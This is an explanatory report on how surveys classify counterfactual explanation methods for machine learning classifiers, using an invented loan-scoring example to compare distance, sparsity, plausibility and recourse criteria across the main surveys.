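# How surveys classify counterfactual explanation methods: criteria based on the instance, the data and the user

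## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what does a method optimise to find one?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a particular case for a machine learning model to reach a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's model rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions. They knew of one close predecessor, work by Martens and Provost on finding which words to delete from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) credits Martens and Provost with introducing the idea.

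Counterfactual explanations appeal largely because they can leave out a model's internal workings. An applicant can learn that her income was £15,000 too low without hearing about any of the millions of internal variables a modern model may contain. European law has moved in a similar direction. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation. A national court could, however, accept an account of how far a variation in the customer's data would have changed the result. There are usually a great many such variations, and much of the research consists of competing ways to choose which one to report.

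### A refused loan in numbers

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It receives the case as a list of values, one for each feature, such as income or debt. The instance, written x, is the case whose outcome someone wants explained. A counterfactual is an altered version of x that the classifier puts in a different class. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) calls a counterfactual valid if the classifier gives it the class the person wanted. Some methods produce output that fails this test.

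An invented example, small enough to check by hand, makes the difficulty plain. A bank's classifier looks at three features: yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands, and years in the current job. It computes

score = income − debt + 4 × years

and approves the loan at 40 or more. The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20 and two years in her job, or (40, 20, 2) for short. Her score is 40 − 20 + 8 = 28, so the bank refuses. She is 12 points short, and here are four ways to make them up.

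| Candidate | Income, debt, years | What differs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 20, 2) | income up by 12 | 52 − 20 + 8 = 40 |
| B | (40, 8, 2) | debt down by 12 | 40 − 8 + 8 = 40 |
| C | (40, 20, 5) | three more years in the job | 40 − 20 + 20 = 40 |
| D | (46, 14, 2) | income up by 6, debt down by 6 | 46 − 14 + 8 = 40 |

All four are valid, as is an income of 90 with everything else unchanged, or any other combination that scores at least 40. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which several witnesses tell the same event differently. Each of the four statements is true of the model, and validity alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

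A valid counterfactual may still describe a profile the applicant cannot reach. Whether she can reach it is a question of recourse, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. If the bank retrains its model before she applies again, none of the four candidates is guaranteed to get her the loan. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions she can ask: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led her to that profile. A counterfactual answers the first question but generally not the second.

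The two answers can differ widely. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) illustrate this with income and length of employment in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, and their example also applies to the invented bank. Suppose the applicant reads candidate A as advice and finds a new job that pays 52. Her years in the current job drop to zero, so her score is 52 − 20 + 0 = 32, and the bank refuses her again. If she instead stays in her job for two years and gets a modest raise to 44, she scores 44 − 20 + 16 = 40 and gets the loan, although her income is well below 52.

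### Minimising a penalty

Something beyond validity has to choose among the candidates, and most methods supply it by posing an optimisation problem. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, write the general problem like this:

e* = argmin penₓ(e), over all e with f(e) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier, e ranges over possible cases, and penₓ(e) is a number that grows as e gets worse as an explanation of x. The method returns e*, the case with the smallest penalty among those that the classifier puts in the other class. The condition f(e) ≠ f(x) ensures validity when there are two classes, but with more than two, the method would specify a target class. The penalty is usually a distance between e and x, so the method looks for the nearest case that the classifier puts in the other class.

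The choice of counterfactual depends on the penalty. With a penalty that counts only differences in money, a method would select C from the table, because C leaves income and debt unchanged. With one that counts only extra years in the job, it would rank C last. The condition treats all approved cases alike, whether they score 40, just enough for approval, or 90. Laugel and colleagues point out that this equivalence does not always hold, and that some methods also use the classifier's score.

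Wachter and colleagues had used the score from the start. With s(e) for the score of case e, y′ for the target score and d for a distance, their method minimises

λ · (s(e) − y′)² + d(x, e)

over e. There is no condition any more. Missing the target has become a cost, added to the cost of moving away from x, and the weight λ (lambda) sets the exchange rate between them. This is the difference between a hard constraint and a penalty term: a constraint excludes every case that violates it, while a penalty term lets a case miss the target a little if it saves enough elsewhere.

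In the loan example, suppose only income can change, and let the distance be the rise in income, t. The applicant is 12 points short, so the method minimises λ(12 − t)² + t. For any λ above 1/24, the minimum is at t = 12 − 1/(2λ); for a smaller λ, the method proposes no change. With λ = 0.1 it proposes a rise of 7, which brings the score to 35. With λ = 1 the rise is 11.5 and the score 39.5, and with λ = 10 they are 11.95 and 39.95. The bank would refuse the applicant in all three cases. The score approaches 40 as λ grows but never reaches it, whereas the constrained problem immediately gives a rise of exactly 12.

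Wachter and colleagues deal with this by solving the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. Formally, they maximise over λ, which would make the penalty for any miss infinite. One could also set the target slightly high. With a target of 41 and λ = 1, the method proposes a rise of 12.5, which is valid but slightly larger than necessary.

The advantage of the weighted form is that it is a single smooth expression whenever the score and the distance are smooth, so it can be given to the same optimisers that train neural networks. These optimisers need a gradient, which a classifier's yes-or-no output doesn't provide. The form is easy to misread because papers differ in which term λ multiplies. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) present it alongside the constrained problem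 and apply λ to the term that measures the change from x, so raising λ moves the answer closer to x. They also report that the plain constrained problem remains very popular in practice, and that existing methods usually find a valid answer but don't guarantee that it makes the smallest change.

A hard constraint can also show that no acceptable answer exists. Ustun and colleagues work with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented bank does, and restrict the search to changes the person can make. If their solver finds no solution, this proves that no permitted change would reverse the decision. If the applicant can alter neither her income nor her debt and can wait two years at most, her best possible score is 40 − 20 + 16 = 36, which is too low, so the constrained problem has no solution. The weighted form with a large λ would still return (40, 20, 4), her highest-scoring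 option, and someone would have to notice that the bank would refuse it.

A counterfactual can also be valid and close to the original instance but describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. When they searched for changes that would have given a student an average prediction, their method returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by forcing the variable to be 0 or 1.

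Results like these are one reason why later methods require more than a short distance. Verma and colleagues add requirements to the two terms above one at a time. They add a term that discourages changes to many features and another that rises as e moves away from the training data, and they restrict the search to changes in features that a person can alter. Each new requirement can be either a term that is traded off against the others or a constraint that e must satisfy. Karimi and colleagues see an advantage in using a constraint for the number of changed features, because a fixed upper limit keeps the explanation short and leaves the method free to minimise something else.

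Laugel and colleagues warn that many methods are search procedures whose inventors never wrote down what they minimise. The general optimisation problem still helps in reading them, because selecting one valid case over others implies a preference, even if it is unstated.

### Criteria and purposes

Papers on this subject use the word "objective" for two different things. Laugel and colleagues write of the effort a user needs "to meet his/her objective", meaning the outcome the person wants, such as a loan. They also mention reviews that sort methods by "formulated objectives", meaning properties such as closeness to x. To avoid confusion, this report uses "criterion" for a measurable property that a method minimises, maximises or imposes as a constraint, and "purpose" for what the recipient wants the explanation for.

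Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would serve three purposes: helping a person understand why a decision was made, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change for a better result next time. Later authors doubt that the same counterfactual can serve all three. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give the example of age. A counterfactual meant for recourse should not include age, because nobody can become younger, but a decision that depended on age may be one the person should contest. Huang and Grote argue more generally that recourse requires features the person can change before a future decision, while contesting a past decision often requires features the decision-maker should not have used, such as race. Because these two sets of features barely overlap, they conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both purposes.

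That conclusion is persuasive for discrimination but less so for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the bank's file gives the applicant's debt as 20 when she really owes 8. From candidate B, she can learn that the error decided her case and demand a correction. If the file had been right, she would have learned from the same candidate how much to repay. But a method built for recourse might have discarded B early because she cannot find 12,000 to pay off a debt. Even though the criterion worked as intended, she would not have seen the one counterfactual she needed to discover the error.

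Surveys mostly sort methods by criteria because criteria are easier to find than purposes. A reader can usually check a criterion in a method's formula or code, whereas Freiesleben and König complain that many explanation techniques are still introduced without a clear purpose. Sorting by criteria also helps developers choose an algorithm that fits the assumptions they are prepared to make, which is why Verma and colleagues compared 39 papers against one list of properties.

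Laugel and colleagues observe that users' needs are generally unknown and vary from person to person, so whoever selects a criterion is guessing at them. Someone who prefers the nearest case assumes that a small change in the numbers takes the person little effort. Someone who limits the number of changed features, which counts against D, assumes that people follow short explanations more easily. Someone who stays near the training data assumes that the recipient could believe in or reach a combination of values similar to those in the data.

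These are reasonable guesses, but each can be wrong for a given applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for six more months. If getting the raise would itself take six months of hard work, waiting is better. If the person needs the money now and has a better-paid job on offer, the explanation should mention income. The invented applicant faces the same choice between A and C, and it is impossible to tell from her three numbers how soon she needs the loan.

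## How have the main surveys organised the methods?

Since 2019, researchers have published several general surveys of counterfactual methods. The surveys cover many of the same methods but sort them by different criteria: the type of classifier, a checklist of properties, whether the method recommends actions, or how it searches. These criteria determine what a reader can look up, so someone who has a decision tree to explain would do best with a different survey from someone who needs methods that respect an applicant's limits.

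### By type of classifier

*On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) organises methods by type of classifier and sets out how to compute a counterfactual for each. It does so because a method designed for a particular type can exploit the classifier's mathematical form, whereas a black-box method, which uses only the classifier's outputs, can have great difficulty finding good counterfactuals efficiently. The paper surveys existing methods and proposes new ones for some types that the literature had not covered. A reader working with logistic regression, for example, can look up that model and find the optimisation problem to solve.

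The invented bank shows how the form of a model can make a counterfactual easier to find. Its score is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for income, −1 for debt and 4 for years in the job. With such a model, the nearest approved case in straight-line distance always lies in the direction of the weights, so there is no need to search. The change in each feature is its weight times the shortfall of 12, divided by the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 1 + 16 = 18. The applicant's income rises by 0.67, her debt falls by 0.67 and her years in the job rise by 2.67, which brings her score to exactly 40. A decision tree has no such formula, but it divides the possible cases into a finite number of regions and gives every case in a region the same answer, so a method can find the nearest point in each approving region and keep the closest one.

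Sorting methods by classifier shows a reader how to find the nearest case, but is less help in deciding whether to report that case. The formula's answer changes all three features, and an applicant might well prefer candidate C, which requires only three more years in the job.

### By a checklist of properties

Verma and colleagues rated methods against a fixed set of columns, which they call a rubric. For the first version, in 2020, they started from five papers that others had recommended and followed the references. They then searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for "counterfactual explanations", "recourse" and "inverse classification", an older term for altering a case so that a classifier classifies it differently. They included papers from the five years up to the end of July 2020. The main table covers 29 of the 39 papers they collected. The other ten mostly explore counterfactuals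 without proposing a new algorithm.

The rubric has nine columns. Counting the entries gives a picture of the field in mid-2020.

| Column | What it records | Out of 29 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | how much of the classifier the method must see | 10 need only predictions, 9 gradients, 8 everything; 2 can use predictions or gradients |
| Model domain | which types of classifier it can explain | 10 handle any type |
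| Amortised inference | whether a trained method can handle new instances without solving a new problem for each | 1 |
| Multiple counterfactuals | whether it can return several for one instance | 8 |
| Sparsity | whether and how it keeps the number of changed features small | 18 |
| Data manifold | whether it keeps counterfactuals near the training data | 11 |
| Causal relation | whether it respects causal links between features | 3 |
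| Feature preference | whether it considers which features the person can change | 10 |
| Categorical distance function | whether it measures distance separately for features such as occupation | 6 |

The columns for sparsity, data manifold, causal relation and feature preference cover criteria that a method may be designed to meet. The remaining columns mostly describe what a method requires and how it works. Closeness has no column, presumably because nearly every method minimises some distance.

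A developer can read the table starting from a method or from a list of requirements. In 2020, a developer who wanted all four of those criteria would have found no method that met them. Three methods came closest, each lacking one criterion. The method by Dandl and colleagues lacks the causal relation, the one by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma lacks sparsity, and the one by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera lacks closeness to the training data.

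For sparsity, the entry is often more than a yes or no, because methods achieve it in different ways. Some add a penalty, and others impose a hard limit. Some find a counterfactual first and then prune it, restoring the features that changed least to their original values as long as the new prediction still holds. Suppose such a method has found (53, 19, 2) for the loan applicant, with a score of 42. It puts her debt back to 20, the score drops to 41, and the bank still approves, so income is the only change left in the explanation.

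*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) extended the review to more than 350 papers, about nine times as many as in 2020. The counts above therefore reflect an early stage of the field, and the later version is the better guide for choosing a method.

### Explanations and recommended actions

Karimi and colleagues cover only algorithmic recourse. They published the final version of their survey in December 2022, but the 60 entries in their table date from March 2014 to November 2020. They refer to more than 50 technical papers and call their literature review extensive, but they list no search terms or inclusion rules when describing its scope.

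They mainly divide the methods into those that find what profile would have got the loan and those that find what actions would have led to that profile. They write each task as an optimisation problem. An explanation method searches for the nearest plausible profile that gets a different decision. A recommendation method minimises cost(a; x), the effort that an action a takes for a person with profile x, on condition that the classifier approves the profile she has after acting. Predicting that later profile requires a causal model, because one change can cause others.

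Suppose the applicant can raise her income only by changing jobs, which resets her years in the job to zero. The nearest profile that differs only in income is still candidate A, at 52. But the smallest action that works is to find a job that pays 60, since 60 − 20 + 0 = 40. This takes her to (60, 20, 0), which is also a valid counterfactual, although a distant one, so Karimi and colleagues say that solving the second problem also yields an explanation. They argue that recommendations should take priority when the aim is recourse.

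Most of the methods they reviewed nevertheless produce explanations. The obstacle is the causal model, which observational data alone cannot pin down.

The first part of the table describes the problem a method solves, by type of classifier, constraints and type of data. The constraints include diversity, sparsity, three varieties of plausibility, and actionability, which can be unconditional or depend on circumstances (age can only go up). The second part describes how the method solves the problem, listing the algorithmic tool, the access it requires and whether the developers analysed properties such as running time. Instead of yes or no, Karimi and colleagues use four symbols, which mark settings that the developers tested, natural extensions of the algorithm, partial support and no support.

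The access column may be the most useful for an outsider. Karimi and colleagues point out that a company is unlikely to give a third party its training data, its model's parameters or even unlimited queries. An advice service for rejected applicants could therefore rule out many of the methods in the table by access alone. Karimi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, since the methods work in different settings.

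### By definition, and by search strategy

Stepin and colleagues (2021) paid more attention to what researchers mean by their terms. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, they covered 113 studies of contrastive and counterfactual explanation going back to the 1970s. They carefully described how they found the literature, then analysed it using networks, tables and statistics. Their survey is the one to consult on how the vocabulary developed, or on uses beyond classification, such as planning and recommendation.

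One distinction in that literature is between contrastive and counterfactual questions. A contrastive question compares two outcomes, for example by asking why one customer got a loan and another didn't. A counterfactual question varies a single case, for example by asking whether a customer would have got the loan with a higher income. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, sees no practical difference between them in explainable AI, because both aim to find what would have changed the decision.

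Guidotti was more interested in how the methods find counterfactuals. Because terminology varies, he considered a systematic keyword search practically impossible. He began with highly cited conference papers, followed citations in both directions for up to two steps, and added searches on Google and Google Scholar. He kept officially published papers, unpublished ones with a fair number of citations, and methods with a well-documented software library. This procedure works well when terminology is inconsistent, but it favours research that had already attracted attention.

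His table has 60 rows, and he sorts them first by search strategy:

- **Optimisation** (30 rows). The developers write a loss function that expresses the properties they want and use an existing algorithm to minimise it. The method of Wachter and colleagues belongs here.
- **Heuristic search** (20 rows). The method improves its candidates through local choices, which is usually faster but may miss the best answer. Growing Spheres, for instance, scatters random cases in a sphere around the instance and halves the radius until none of them changes the prediction. It then goes back one step and returns the closest case that does.
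- **Decision tree** (5 rows). The method trains a tree to imitate the classifier and reads the counterfactual off its branches.
- **Instance-based** (4 rows). The method picks a similar case from a dataset. The bank would look through its past applicants and show the woman an approved one who resembled her.

The remaining row is brute force, which tries every combination of values on a grid. Ten alternative values for each of the bank's three features give 1,330 altered profiles to check. Twenty features would give more than 10²⁰, so hardly anyone uses brute force. Guidotti concedes that the instance-based and decision-tree strategies could count as heuristic search.

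He also lists eight properties of counterfactuals. His definitions are easier to compare when applied to the four candidates from the loan example: A (income up by 12), B (debt down by 12), C (three more years in the job) and D (income up by 6, debt down by 6).

| Property | Guidotti's requirement | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | the classifier gives a different answer | all four pass |
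| Minimality, or sparsity | no other valid counterfactual changes fewer features | D fails, because it changes two |
| Similarity, or closeness | the distance from the instance is below a set limit | if the limit on the total change is 10, only C passes |
| Plausibility | values stay within the range in the data, and the case is not an outlier | B fails if no known applicant has a debt as low as 8 |
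| Discriminative power | a person comparing the two cases could see why the answers differ | depends on who is looking |
| Actionability | only changeable features differ | B and D fail if she cannot repay any debt |
| Causality | known causal links between features still hold | A fails if higher pay means a new job |
| Diversity | the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another as much as possible | A, B and C together are more useful than incomes of 52, 53 and 54 |

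These properties differ in kind. Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals, so the term doesn't apply to C alone. Discriminative power depends on human judgement, but Guidotti notes that researchers usually measure it with a simple model instead of a person.

Three further properties belong to the explainer, Guidotti's word for the method that produces the counterfactuals. An efficient explainer is fast enough for real use. A stable one gives similar explanations to similar people who received the same decision. A fair one returns counterfactuals that would remain valid if the person belonged to a different demographic group. Whether an explainer is fair also depends heavily on the classifier. If a bank's model approves a 10-year loan for one ethnic group and refuses it for another, the explainer may be unfair solely because of the model.

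The table has columns for validity, actionability and causality, but none for plausibility. Guidotti leaves it out because penalising implausible cases does not guarantee a plausible result. He trusts only endogenous explainers to produce plausible results. These explainers return cases from a dataset or build new ones entirely from feature values that occur in it. Most methods in the table are exogenous, meaning they may use values that appear nowhere in the data.

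His argument holds for methods that return a real case, as long as that case is not an outlier. It is weaker for methods that recombine observed values. An income of 90, a debt of 0 and zero years in the job might each occur among the bank's applicants without any applicant resembling (90, 0, 0). Such a case could be an outlier and therefore implausible by Guidotti's definition.

Guidotti also reviews earlier surveys. He finds no real taxonomy in Artelt and Hammer, and one that is not very detailed in Stepin and colleagues. He describes the survey by Verma and colleagues as very high-level, with no indication of how the methods return counterfactuals. He says that Karimi and colleagues provide a detailed taxonomy similar to his own, but that they too give only an overview of the individual methods. He also mentions a short survey by Keane and colleagues on how adequately researchers have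 evaluated their explainers.

These verdicts reflect Guidotti's wish for a survey to explain each algorithm, as his own does. His judgement of Stepin and colleagues is disputable, since *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* credits them with a detailed taxonomy. He is too hard on Verma and colleagues, whose 2020 text names the optimisers that various methods use and explains the pruning procedure described above. His criticism concerns that early version and cannot be assumed to apply to the 2024 one.

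### Two methods in three surveys

MACE and DiCE, both from 2020, appear in all three large tables. Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera developed MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations), and Mothilal, Sharma and Tan developed DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations).

MACE translates the classifier, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any case makes all the formulas true. For the loan applicant, let the distance be the sum of the changes in the three features. MACE might first check whether the bank would approve any case within a distance of 4. It would, since C is at distance 3. The bank would approve no case within a distance of 2, because even two more years in the job add only 8 points. MACE closes in on 3 by repeatedly halving the gap between the largest distance that failed and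 the smallest that worked.

DiCE uses a gradient-based optimiser to search for several counterfactuals together. It minimises the candidates' average distance from the desired prediction plus their average distance from the instance, minus a reward for differences among the candidates. Two weights set the balance among these three terms.

| Survey | MACE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, 2020 | needs the complete model; linear models; hard constraint for sparsity; considers feature preference | needs gradients; differentiable models; penalty and pruning for sparsity; does not consider feature preference |
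| Karimi and colleagues | satisfiability solver; needs the complete model | gradient-based optimisation; needs gradients |
| Guidotti | optimisation; works with any model | optimisation; differentiable models; lets the user fix features |

The entries for MACE conflict. Guidotti marks it as model-agnostic, as its name suggests, and defines that as being able to explain any black box. Karimi, Barthe and Valera, who worked on both MACE and the survey, list it there as requiring full access. MACE is agnostic in the sense that the same procedure works for different types of model, but somebody with access to the whole model must first translate it into logic. An advice service that could only send queries to the bank could not use MACE.

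The surveys agree about gradients for DiCE but differ on whether the method accounts for what a person can change. Verma and colleagues mark it "No" for feature preference, while Guidotti reports that users can specify which features must stay fixed. Someone relying only on Verma and colleagues' rubric might wrongly reject DiCE for an applicant who cannot reduce her debt.

Guidotti also groups solver-based and gradient-based methods under the broad category of optimisation, whereas Karimi and colleagues distinguish between them. Solver-based methods such as MACE typically guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual if one exists. A gradient-based method may return one that is only better than its immediate neighbours. A bank that has to tell an applicant the smallest sufficient change would care more about this difference than about the fact that both methods use optimisation.

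### Specialised and more recent surveys

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2022) focused on causality and sorted algorithms by the theories behind them. They concluded that the model-agnostic methods of the time lacked a formal causal basis, so an explanation from one of them may reflect only a correlation. This objection is broader than the three positive entries in the causal column of the 2020 rubric would suggest.

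*A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2023) covers explanations for classifiers whose input is a graph, such as a molecule or a social network. A counterfactual for a graph may add or remove a connection, so a list of altered feature values, like the loan applicant's, does not describe everything that can change.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on robustness in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* because earlier studies had found severe robustness problems in leading methods. A counterfactual that isn't robust may stop being valid after a small change. All four candidates in the loan example score exactly 40, so if the bank raised its threshold to 41, none of them would get the applicant her loan. Guidotti's list includes robustness only as another name for stability, which means that similar people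 receive similar explanations.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) classifies methods along three independent dimensions. The first is the type of data, such as text, images or tables. The second is construction, which ranges from changing raw inputs to changing whole concepts, and from adversarial alterations to causally grounded ones. The third is use, which can be explanation, fairness auditing, recourse or causal inference. This classification comes closer to sorting by purpose than the rubric of Verma and colleagues or Guidotti's strategies do, and it allows one technique to appear under several uses. It does not specify what information a method needs for a given use, which is the question Laugel and colleagues had built their 2023 classification of criteria around.

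## How do criteria that need only the instance differ from those that need more?

Laugel and colleagues sort criteria by the information each one depends on. Some depend only on the instance x, and some also depend on a set of data points X, such as the bank's past applicants. Others depend on the user U, the person who receives the explanation.

| | Instance-only | Data-context | User-context |
|---|---|---|---|
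| Criteria | closeness, sparsity | local density, proximity, path density, justification | actionability, causality, personalisation |
| Depends on | x | x and X | x and U, with X optional |

Laugel and colleagues call the first group "general", but "instance-only" is more precise. The data-context criteria measure how well a counterfactual e agrees with known cases, and "proximity" in this table means nearness to those cases, not to x. The user-context criteria measure how well e suits the user, given what she can change and what she already knows. The data X is optional for the user-context criteria because listing the features she can change requires no data, though estimating a causal model probably would.

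Criteria can be placed in the table according to the information needed to compute them. Suppose an advice service takes on the rejected loan applicant. It can compute closeness and sparsity from her file and a proposed profile alone. For a data-context criterion, it also needs records of other applicants, which the bank holds and may refuse to share. For a user-context criterion, it has to ask her. The bank already has the records but would also have to question her, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender can take people's needs and preferences into account only by intruding further into their lives.

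The groups also differ in what can make an explanation outdated. If the bank updates its records, a data-context criterion may select a different counterfactual even though neither the applicant nor the classifier has changed.

How much access to the classifier a method requires is a separate matter. MACE requires the whole model, while Growing Spheres requires only its predictions. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for people who have no data and cannot inspect the model. Their example is a physician who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing how it works or which patients' records it was trained on.

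### Measuring the size of a change

Three formulas cover most of the instance-only group. In each, k runs over the features.

- **l1 distance:** Σ |eₖ − xₖ|, the sum of the changes
- **l2 distance:** √Σ (eₖ − xₖ)², the straight-line distance
- **l0 distance:** the number of features for which eₖ ≠ xₖ

The l1 and l2 distances measure closeness, and l0 measures sparsity. (Mathematicians would not call l0 a true distance, but the name has stuck.) For the four candidates from the loan example they give these values:

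| Candidate | What differs | l1 | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income up by 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| B | debt down by 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| C | three more years in the job | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | income up by 6, debt down by 6 | 12 | 8.5 | 2 |

A method that minimises l1 picks C, which is at a distance of 3, while the others are at 12. A and D are equally close by l1, but D is closer by l2 and A is closer by l0. D is closer by l2 because that formula squares each change before adding them up, so two changes of 6 count for less than one of 12.

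The same difference appears when a method can choose any approved profile instead of one of these four. To gain 12 points with the smallest l1 distance, a method should change only years in the job, the feature with the largest weight, which gives C again. To minimize l2 distance, it should spread the change across the features, as in the nearest approved profile calculated earlier, (40.67, 19.33, 4.67), which is at a distance of 2.83.

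Many methods use l1 as a substitute for l0 because the l0 count jumps whenever a feature starts to differ, so a gradient-based optimiser can't use it. The l1 distance changes gradually and still tends to leave most features unchanged, which was one of the reasons Wachter and colleagues gave for choosing it.

It doesn't always do so. Suppose the applicant can wait at most two years. Two years add 8 points, and the closest profile gains the other 4 from a small change in income or debt. That profile is at an l1 distance of 6 but changes two features, whereas A changes only one and is at a distance of 12.

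Developers can combine the formulas instead of choosing one. Karimi and colleagues describe the distance in MACE as a weighted sum of l0, l1, l2 and the largest single change, after each feature's change is scaled by its spread. This makes the distance flexible, but someone has to set the four weights.

### Penalty, limit or later step

Closeness and sparsity conflict in the loan example even without a limit on waiting. Under l2, the nearest approved profile that changes three features is at a distance of 2.83. If only two features may change, the nearest has a little more income and 2.82 more years, at a distance of 2.91. If only one may change, the nearest is C, at 3.00. Limiting the explanation to a single feature therefore increases the distance by about 6%, which most applicants would presumably accept.

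The choice between a penalty, a hard limit and pruning after the search can also change the answer. The 2017 paper on Growing Spheres starts from a penalty:

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ ‖x − e‖₀

The first term is the l2 distance, the second counts the changed features, and γ (gamma) is the penalty for each changed feature. In the loan example, the three-feature profile is the best answer if γ is below about 0.08, and C is the best if γ is above about 0.09. Between those values, the best answer changes two features. It would be hard to explain to an applicant, or to a bank's compliance department, why γ should be 0.07 rather than 0.1.

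A hard limit on the number of changed features, ‖e − x‖₀ ≤ s, avoids this problem because the developer has to choose only s, a whole number that anyone can understand. But the limit applies however much farther from x the remaining counterfactuals are. If the applicant can wait only two years, a limit of one feature rules out the profile at an l1 distance of 6 and leaves only A and B, at a distance of 12.

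In Growing Spheres, Laugel and colleagues handle the two terms of the objective one after the other, because the combined objective is discontinuous and the method has no access to the model's internals. The algorithm first finds the nearest case in the other class. It then resets features to their original values, starting with the smallest changes, and stops when a reset would undo the new prediction.

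Suppose the search finds the three-feature profile exactly. The smallest changes are to income and debt. If the algorithm resets income to 40, the score falls to 39.33 and the bank refuses, so the algorithm stops and returns all three changes. With γ = 1, the value used in the 2017 experiments, the objective to be minimized is 2.83 + 3 = 5.83 for that answer but only 3 + 1 = 4 for C, so the algorithm has missed a better solution.

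The failure extends beyond this example. Resetting a feature always brings a case nearer to x. If the search had found the nearest case in the other class, no reset could succeed, because the result would be an even nearer case in that class. The later step can therefore only remove changes that an imperfect search left in.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced DiCE, reports that a sparsity step after the search reduced the number of changed features on every dataset and brought the counterfactuals closer to the instance on continuous features. Sparsity and closeness could improve together because the search had left room for improvement on both. However, the step lowered diversity, measured by counting the features that differ between the counterfactuals in a set.

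The step is still useful because imperfect searches are common. In one experiment, the Growing Spheres researchers explained a model that used 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. For a model that told handwritten 8s from 9s, the explanations changed at most 62 of 784 pixels. These are large reductions, although nine changes is still a lot for a reader to take in. The researchers counted changed features but didn't report distances, so their results can't show how much closeness is lost at a given level of sparsity.

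In their 2023 review, Laugel and colleagues cite Growing Spheres for the claim that sparsity often conflicts with closeness. Arithmetic like the sequence 2.83, 2.91 and 3.00 supports the claim better, as do benchmarks that report both criteria. In one such benchmark, *DiCoFlex* (2025), a method for generating several counterfactuals at once did well on closeness, plausibility and diversity, but its sparsity was slightly worse.

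Papers differ on whether a high or a low sparsity score means fewer changes, so published figures may not be directly comparable. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) a lower score means fewer changes, while in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) a higher one does.

### Closeness that already uses other data

The distances in the loan example depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If the bank recorded time in the job in months, C would be a change of 36 instead of 3, and a method that minimised l1 would rank it last. The applicant, the classifier's decisions and the three extra years would be the same.

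Growing Spheres assumes that all features are "scaled to the same range". Scaling pixels requires no data, because the image format fixes the darkest and lightest values. But the number of times people have shared an article has no natural maximum, so its range has to come from a dataset or from somebody's judgement. A method designed to work without any data can therefore need some to scale the features.

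Wachter and colleagues use the data openly. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is a measure of how much the feature typically varies:

MADₖ = median of |Xⱼₖ − medianₖ| over all cases j in the data

d(x, e) = Σ |eₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 25, 36, 48, 60 and 95. The median is 48, and the incomes differ from it by 23, 12, 0, 12 and 47. The median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 12. It would still be 12 if the richest applicant had earned 950, but the standard deviation would be much larger. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly for this robustness to outliers.

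Suppose the deviations are 12 for income, 6 for debt and 1 for years in the job. Candidate A is now at a distance of 12/12 = 1, D at 6/12 + 6/6 = 1.5, B at 12/6 = 2 and C at 3/1 = 3. C, which was the closest, is now the furthest. Before the weighting, moving one unit of distance gained 4 points through years and 1 through income. After it, moving one unit gains 4 points through years, 6 through debt and 12 through income. Recording years as months no longer affects the distance, because the deviation would become 12 months and the division would cancel the change.

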